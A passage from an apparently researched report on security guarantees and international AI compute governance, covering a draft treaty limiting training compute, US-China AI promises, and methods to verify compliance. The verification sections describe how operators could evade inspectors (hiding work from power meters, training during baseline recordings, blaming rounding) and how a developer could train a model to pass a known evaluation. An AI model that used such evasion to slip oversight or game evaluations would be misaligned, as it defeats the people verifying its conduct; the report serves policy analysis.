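The observers only monitor and report, while the United States acts as guarantor. In a separate memorandum with Israel, it promised to consider diplomatic, economic and military measures if a violation threatened the treaty. Egypt objected that the memorandum was aimed at it. But the United States has given Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid since the late 1980s, and American law makes much of that aid conditional on Egypt keeping the treaty. If Egypt broke the treaty, it would therefore start losing aid in the next American budget, without the United States having to use force.

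The arrangement has survived the murder of the Egyptian president who signed the treaty, two changes of government during the Arab Spring, and the war in Gaza. It has also been flexible enough for Israel to let Egypt exceed the troop limits to fight militants in Sinai, though in 2025 Israeli officials complained that Egypt had gone too far. The guarantee is not the only reason the arrangement has lasted. Egypt also got back its land, Israel remained the stronger military power, and neither government wanted another war. Walter's conditions were easier to meet here than in Ukraine because the guarantor was much stronger than either party and both wanted its money.

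### The talks on Ukraine

Negotiators trying to end Russia's war against Ukraine have returned to the questions that the Budapest Memorandum left unresolved. When the two countries discussed draft terms in spring 2022, Russia wanted the guarantors to defend Ukraine only if all of them agreed. Russia would have been a guarantor itself, so it could have blocked any response to its own attack.

In August 2025, after Donald Trump met Vladimir Putin in Alaska, the American envoy Steve Witkoff claimed that Russia would accept protection for Ukraine similar to Article 5 of the NATO treaty. The next month, 26 countries promised to contribute to a force on land, at sea or in the air after a ceasefire. In December, Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said that the United States had offered guarantees for 15 years and that he wanted them to last decades longer. France, Britain and Ukraine signed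 a declaration of intent on the multinational force in early 2026, but the governments involved have not settled who would send troops or how they would respond to an attack.

By November 2026, American negotiators had privately ruled out troops or bases in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). They were offering an "Article 5-like" arrangement without specifying who would respond or whether anyone would have to fight. Article 5 itself lets each ally decide what action is necessary, but NATO members also have a joint command and decades of common planning, and many have allied troops on their soil. A looser arrangement would lack all of these.

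Zelensky complained that he had seen nothing on paper and insisted that a guarantee must outlast Trump's term. He had good reason to worry about depending on one leader. Haile Selassie had given Sudan's rebels his personal word, but army officers overthrew him two years after their settlement.

Russia's position makes the problem harder. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 9 November that any guarantees would have to be acceptable to Moscow. Russian officials had called foreign troops in Ukraine "absolutely unacceptable" and a "legitimate target", though an American official told the Kyiv Independent that Putin seemed more open in private to an Article 5-like deal. Rublev and Fenin (2026), in *Расторгнуть контакт*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, also reported that Russia opposed foreign troops and any NATO presence. Moscow has an obvious reason to object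 most to the measures that would make another attack hardest, so it may be most willing to accept a guarantee that it does not expect anyone to honour.

Ukrainian membership of NATO is also still under discussion. According to Zelensky, American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas, its partly occupied eastern region, in exchange for joining. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected Ukrainian membership again on 20 November.

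The American general Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, joined talks in Kyiv on 30 November. According to UA.News' *Zelenskyy Summarized the Results of Talks with the U.S. and the EU* (2026), Zelensky said that the guarantees were directly linked to the plan for rebuilding Ukraine and that officials would work out the details before a summit with the United States. On 4 December, Ukraine, the United States and European governments called the guarantees "essential" to a settlement and urged Russia to agree on a date for talks. Their joint statement, published by the British Prime Minister's Office as *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026), contains no terms for the guarantees.

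### What enforces the guarantee

A guarantee is itself a promise, which the guarantor may be tempted to break. The parties could ask another state to guarantee the guarantor, but they would then have to trust that state instead. The chain has to end with a guarantor that would rather act than not, so the parties need to raise I or A, or lower F, in the condition above.

Stationing troops in a country makes it harder for a guarantor to abandon it. Thomas Schelling argued that the small American garrison in West Berlin protected the city because its soldiers could die there, which would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war. Troops also involve the guarantor from the first day, before its politicians can find reasons to delay. But casualties can instead lead a guarantor to withdraw, so troops work as a guarantee only if it cares enough about the outcome to stay. A bomb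 killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in October 1983, and the United States pulled its peacekeepers out of the city four months later. Belgium withdrew from the UN force in Rwanda after extremists murdered ten of its soldiers in April 1994, as the genocide was beginning.

Money and weapons help most when the guarantor hands them over before a crisis, because it cannot take them back once the crisis comes. Air defences already in Ukraine would work whoever was US president. Investment in reconstruction could give foreign governments a larger interest in peace, but companies can write off a factory, and a government may decide that a bargain with the attacker would protect its investments with smaller losses than a war. Aid that continues from year to year, like Egypt's, gives the guarantor something to withhold, but the guarantor can also end the aid for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

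A guarantee can be made automatic, so that the guarantor does not have to decide whether to respond after a violation. A parliament could approve a response in advance, or a treaty could include a snapback clause like the one in the Iran deal. South Vietnam had only a private promise from Richard Nixon, who told its president in January 1973 that the United States would respond with full force if North Vietnam broke the peace agreement. Congress had not approved the promise. That summer it voted to end American combat in Indochina, and Saigon fell in April 1975.

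Governments will accept automatic sanctions more readily than automatic war. When diplomats drafted the NATO treaty in 1949, American senators would not give up Congress's power to decide on war, so Article 5 left each ally to choose its own response. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops in Western Europe for most of the Cold War, and their presence probably did more than the treaty's wording to convince Moscow that America would fight.

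## What an agreement on AI compute would restrict, and what states have promised so far

No two governments have yet agreed to limit the compute they use for AI. Researchers have drafted such an agreement in detail, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, have made each other only a few modest promises about the technology.

### Why proposals target compute

Developers can make an AI system more capable by training it with more compute or by improving its *algorithms*, the methods by which it learns from data. Training produces numbers called *weights*, which determine how the system behaves. Algorithms and weights are information, so anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad, and nobody can take them back once they are public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates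 that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because the weights of many such models are public, the paper concludes that no agreement could stop people from using those models.

An AI chip, by contrast, is an object that somebody has to manufacture, ship and power. Developers need thousands of chips to train the most advanced systems, and inspectors can count them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

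A limit on compute is a rough substitute for a limit on what AI systems can do, which would be closer to what governments fear. Negotiators can write a compute limit into a treaty as a number. Nobody can reliably predict the abilities of a new system before training it, and afterwards it may be too late.

### The chip supply chain

A handful of companies control the hardest steps in making AI chips. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Printing such fine circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, which feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and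 Micron in the United States dominate that market, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement.

An international body could therefore follow most new chips from a few factories to the data centres that install them. A country outside the agreement would also find it hard to make its own chips. China is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, and its companies already make some notable AI chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American policy, so his estimate is hardly neutral. If China catches up, there will be a second supply chain, and an agreement that left China out could no longer control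 who gets chips.

Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem, because China claims the island and would not accept it as an equal party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect those facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

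### What an agreement could limit

Negotiators could limit compute in several ways:

- *The size of training runs.* Developers may not use more than a certain number of FLOP to train a model.
- *The size of chip clusters.* Nobody may connect more than a certain number of chips without supervision.
- *Production.* Factories may make only so many AI chips a year.
- *Location.* Owners must keep their chips at sites they have declared.

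A limit on training runs comes closest to the danger, but it restricts how people use chips, which outsiders cannot easily see. The total compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. An H100 running at half its top speed, in a low-precision format common in AI training, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them would therefore need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters get there much sooner:

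| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

These times are somewhat too short for the larger clusters, because chips waste more time waiting for one another as their number grows. But a company with a very large data centre could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in an afternoon. A limit on training runs therefore needs a supporting limit on unsupervised clusters, and inspectors can supervise the large clusters only if they know where those clusters are.

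A production cap is the least targeted limit because it also restricts harmless uses of chips. Its main purpose is to slow a state that leaves the agreement by limiting the stock of chips it has when it leaves.

### The terms of the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine all of these limits. They want to halt progress towards *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, for as long as it takes to learn how to build it safely, which they think could be decades. Their main terms are:

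| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared sites, with a full register within 120 days and an update at least every 90 days |
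| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and prior approval |
| Making AI chips | Only in monitored factories, with a possible cap on yearly output |
| Selling AI chips or the machines that make them to outsiders | Normally refused |
| Leaving the agreement | 12 months, during which the state helps to neutralise its large clusters |

This would be a very deep agreement, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit, and leading developers have used far more. All of them would have to stop training at that scale, although they could keep running the models they already have.

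The draft also addresses some familiar ways around a numerical limit. Just as Japan built cruisers whose guns it could later replace, a developer might split a large cluster into small ones and connect them. The draft therefore counts chips joined by fast links as one cluster, and forbids owners to break up clusters to avoid the rule. Inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended, because the draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

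An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could lower a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would also approve surprise inspections, so the consensus rule would seem to let either country block an inspection of itself, much as a permanent member can block action in the UN Security Council. But each country would also verify and enforce the agreement separately, using its own intelligence services.

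If a state moves towards superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the agreement, the others may take "protective actions" against it. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, these escalate from sanctions to cyber operations to the seizure or disabling of hardware.

The exit clause would close the gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that North Korea used. But a government that leaves in order to race has little reason to spend a year dismantling its data centres first. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in about four months. Much therefore depends on whether the other parties would act before the year ended.

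### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is close to accepting their terms. They also list drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and investors, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspectors will learn secrets. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because they consider human extinction likely without an agreement. A government that considers extinction much less likely would reasonably reject the terms.

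Some critics would prefer to stop development only when systems become dangerous. Supporters of an earlier limit reply that nobody knows how to recognise that point in advance. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, an agreement would also have to control who runs it, which would require more intrusive inspections than a limit on training.

A more technical objection is that a fixed compute threshold gets weaker every year. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week, without anyone's approval. Single discoveries can speed this up. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about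 seven.

To address this, the draft also bans research that would make AI training more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, which makes monitoring conceivable. But inspectors would have less to count here than in any other part of the agreement, because people can develop ideas without a factory. Limits on training also don't restrict the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, and developers have begun to get better results by increasing it.

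Civil libertarians might object that a government could abuse its powers to track chips, training runs and researchers. The draft accepts this risk but argues that the present course is worse, because it could leave a few people in a private company in control of a superintelligence with little public oversight.

Others worry that the agreement does too little because it leaves the chips in existence. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give other states far longer to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

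Finally, states that never join could build what the members have given up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all the advanced chips, and that outsiders would struggle to replace their own chips as they wore out. This argument is fairly strong for hardware but weaker for algorithms, and the team accepts that many years of research outside the coalition could cancel the coalition's advantage. The team also cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that seek forbidden technology, but heavy sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

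### What the United States and China have promised

Governments have so far promised much less. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Officials from the two countries had held a formal dialogue on AI that May, but more than two years passed without another. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

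They announced its form after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both accounts say the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list doesn't mention this. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

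The difference in names probably matters little, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The vagueness of the channel matters more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up the channel and that he expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Later that month, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) still described an agreement in principle to explore a notification system.

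Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese foreign ministry's more general account, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

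Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He said he was open to "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His position seems to leave room for an understanding with China but very little for a treaty with an international inspectorate. Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

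None of these promises limits compute, and no penalty for breaking them has been made public. The dialogue is the easiest to check, because each government knows whether the other attended. The incident channel is harder to check, because if a Chinese laboratory loses control of a system and the Chinese government does not report it, the US government will find out only if the damage spreads or its spies discover it.

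The promises about military decisions are even harder to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the two governments have also not said what counts as a major operation or how much human involvement is enough. But both sides have good reasons of their own not to let software start a war, so they may keep this promise without any checks.

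Small promises can still help states reach larger ones. Scher and colleagues propose that states work up to their proposed agreement in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for years, whereas there are no known talks on limiting compute.

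### How the incentives compare with nuclear arms control

AI chips earn money, unlike nuclear warheads, so a limit on them costs a country income every year even if its rivals comply perfectly. Companies that expect the limit to hurt their business will lobby against joining the agreement and later for leaving it. Nuclear power also has commercial value, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with this by protecting civilian reactors. The draft similarly lets members run existing AI systems and share access to supervised chips. But power companies can operate without nuclear weapons, whereas many AI companies want to sell what the agreement would forbid.

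Private firms also own most of the chips, so each government would have to restrain its own companies as well as itself. The United States has done this before, by passing laws that bound its firms after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

Few states can build nuclear weapons or advanced AI, but outsiders matter more for AI. For decades, two governments could limit most of the world's nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four nuclear-armed states outside it. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, they expect the next competitor to need perhaps a couple of years. They also believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. If they are right, one holdout like North Korea could be enough to make the agreement fail.

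For decades, nuclear inspectors have treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The equivalent amount of compute for AI keeps falling as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. But hidden chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, while hidden plutonium lasts for thousands.

Shared danger could make an AI agreement easier to keep than a nuclear one. In the missile game described earlier, a state got 3 a year by complying and 5 by cheating while the other complied. Suppose that cheating now means building a system that brings 5 if it works and −15 if it causes a disaster that its builder also suffers. With a probability q of disaster, cheating is worth

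5(1 − q) − 15q = 5 − 20q,

which is less than 3 if q is above 0.1. A government that believed the risk was higher than that would prefer to comply as long as the other side did, even if nobody could detect or punish a breach. One that put the risk at 1 per cent would expect 4.8 from cheating and would still be tempted. Nuclear weapons created less of this restraint. Their danger lay mainly in their use, so the superpowers were afraid to fire them but still built tens of thousands.

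The calculation also depends on trust. A government that expects its rival to build the system anyway faces the disaster whether or not it complies, and may prefer to finish first. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and has called AI a threat to civilisation, has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him.

Neither government behaves as if the risk were that high. Xi has stressed human control more than Trump has, but China is still building its own chip industry. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA. Frudd reported that after returning from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", so he evidently still expects a large gain for the side that doesn't hold back.

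## Verifying an agreement on AI compute

A limit on compute does little if a government can hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping declared facilities within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding *hidden capacity*, meaning chips or data centres that a party should have declared but did not. They compared eight published proposals and found that these focus mostly on declared facilities. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors also focused mostly on declared facilities, and they missed Iraq's hidden programme.

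### Checking a training run

Inspectors can do part of the first task with existing methods. They can visit a declared data centre, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of its research, such visits could begin almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

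Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Inspectors could require the operator to switch off any chip whose work they cannot check, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort. But idle chips earn nothing, so governments are more likely to accept an agreement that lets permitted work continue.

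In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how developers train AI models. Developers would keep records of their training runs and prove afterwards that the records were true. Suppose a company has permission to train a model with 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100-equivalents, which should take about 28 hours.

The company begins by committing to a record of the training run. It saves regular snapshots of the model's weights, along with the code and data it used between snapshots. It puts each file through a *hash function*, which turns the file into a short string of characters, and gives the strings to the inspectors. They cannot work back from a string to the file, so they learn nothing about the model. The company cannot later pass off an altered file as the original, because the altered file would produce a different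 string.

The inspectors then compare the record with measurements taken outside the chips. Power meters show roughly how hard and how long the chips ran, and devices on the network cables show what data the chips exchanged. If the chips ran at full power for 60 hours but the record shows only a 28-hour run, 32 hours are unexplained.

Finally, the inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them. A secure computer loads the snapshot from the start of a stretch, trains the model with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. The company handed over its strings before learning which stretches the inspectors would pick, so any false entry might be caught.

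The number of checks inspectors need depends on the smallest share of false records they want to catch, not on the size of the data centre. If a share *s* of the records is false, *n* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks would catch a false share of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent probability. In a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 0.1 per cent of the work is the output of 100 chips, which would need about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

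Reruns test only the work that the company declared. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors have to add up the chips' time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider can do this for each customer from usage and billing records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the term *compute accounting* for the full procedure, in which the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A large site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so inspectors who want to rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to account for almost 99 per cent of that work.

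### How well the measurements work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested power measurement on a single Nvidia chip. A sensor clamped to the power supply recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Kimpson built a detector using only recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was idle or running a finished model, and set it to flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors were built from examples of forbidden training, and some did badly when training was disguised in ways those examples did not include. The detection rate of one that Kimpson cites fell to 43 per cent.

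This is the most encouraging result so far, but it comes from a small test on a model that is tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. One false alarm every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips, although a rate estimated from a single alarm is unreliable. The method also needs a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors make that recording, the detector may miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

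A skilled operator could probably hide a lot of computing work from power meters alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the declared capacity, and that reruns could lower the limit on hidden work to 5.9 per cent under the most favourable conditions. In the 90-day example, 5.9 per cent would still be more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

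Rerunning a computation can give a slightly different result even if the operator was honest, because computers round numbers and the order of the steps affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. A dishonest operator can therefore blame rounding for a real discrepancy.

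Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that this excuse is often avoidable. Common AI software gave the same output, down to the last bit, when the rerun used the same software, type of chip and number of simultaneous requests. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip. The results of a few software components still varied from run to run. The experiments covered finished models answering prompts, so somebody still has to show that the method works for training, which matters more for the agreement described in the previous section.

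Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would hash all network traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Passive optical splitters would let each side watch the same signal, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The device should make it very hard to send out the results of a forbidden training run unrecorded, though it would not prevent the run itself. It would work only if guards or cameras could rule out any other connection to the outside. The designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

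Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder option that needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

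Inspections that confirm compliance can also expose secrets. AI companies have more to lose than most companies, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. *Privacy-preserving* checks are meant to prevent such leaks by giving inspectors the result of a test without the data behind it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival states could do this. The operator's data centre produces commitments like the strings above. The two sides also build a neutral data centre, which they inspect and guard together. The operator later sends the real files there, and computers confirm that the files match the commitments. Programs approved by both sides then run the tests, and only the results leave the building.

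The commitments could come from two kinds of hardware. One is *confidential computing*, a security feature of some recent AI chips that shields data while the chip processes it and lets an outsider confirm which program ran. The other is new equipment in the data centre's network that hashes all the traffic. Confidential computing could start sooner, because the chips are already on sale. The network equipment could use simpler processors that both sides make or examine together, whereas nobody can check the whole structure of a finished AI chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such equipment in as little as several months of focused work, but say its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computation but could after five years of serious effort.

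In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a small demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on private data from more than one of them. Each side's data has to stay hidden from the other. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass.

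The three organisations were cooperating, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well the technique would work between enemies. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a country like the United States or China. Inspectors would still need to enter the building to confirm that the chips and cables are what the operator says they are. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment.

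### Six layers of evidence

Since any one method can fail, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining six. Three rely on technology and three on people:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip computed | Flaws or back doors in the chip | On sale, but not proof against a major power |
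| Network taps | Data that the record does not explain | Both sides must accept the hardware | Published designs |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Work missing from the record | Needs a secure computer that both sides trust | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything the staff know | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Could start now |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well | Could start now |
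| National intelligence | False declarations and hidden sites | Other states cannot easily check the evidence | In use |

Weak layers can add up to strong evidence if they fail independently. Six layers, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, would together have an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88). Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but a government that controls the building, the power supply and the staff could weaken several at once, so the real figure would be lower.

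They also warn that an operator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most of the mechanisms they reviewed to need years of development, but they argue that giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for missing technology. That would let an agreement start earlier but would expose more secrets.

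### Following new chips from the factory

The second task is easier because few plants can make AI chips. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Members would normally refuse to transfer chips to outsiders, and any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough today. A lower compute threshold would not weaken the scheme much, because inspectors follow individual chips whatever the size of the cluster they end up in. But smaller thefts would then matter more, and in the long run a secret factory making less advanced chips might become possible.

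American export controls show where tracking can fail. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but chips sold legally in other countries have repeatedly been diverted, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and advanced AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported, citing NBC. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours. The actual number of chips was probably smaller, since servers contain other expensive parts, and the charges have not been proven.

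Even a tenth of that number would matter for a treaty. The case suggests that inspectors need to track chips after the first sale, because a chip's paperwork may be in order when it leaves the seller. Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that authorities discovered, so nobody can infer the total from them. A treaty would also change the incentives. Chinese companies now evade restrictions that their government opposes, but under a treaty Beijing would have promised to help stop the smuggling. A government that wanted to cheat could still help the smugglers instead.

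### Location checks and American law

One way to track a chip after its sale is to time its replies. A server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, because the signal has to travel both ways. If the answer arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 km away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer.

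The inspectors also need to know that the right chip answered, so each chip signs its replies with a secret key stored inside it. MIRI warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. Better protection would require new chips or added hardware. Still, a location check needs no site visit and may reveal only the chip's general area, which makes it less useful to spies than an inspection.

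The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips sent abroad. The department would choose from options that include timed signals and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits would give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, though the department could make the audits random.

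The chip industry has disputed whether the requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

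The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but in early December 2026 the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

Nvidia has meanwhile started tracking some chips itself. On 30 November it said it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict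 guidelines attached*. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is a program on the customer's servers, not a locator built into the chip. It therefore depends a good deal on the customer's cooperation, and a smuggler is unlikely to install it.

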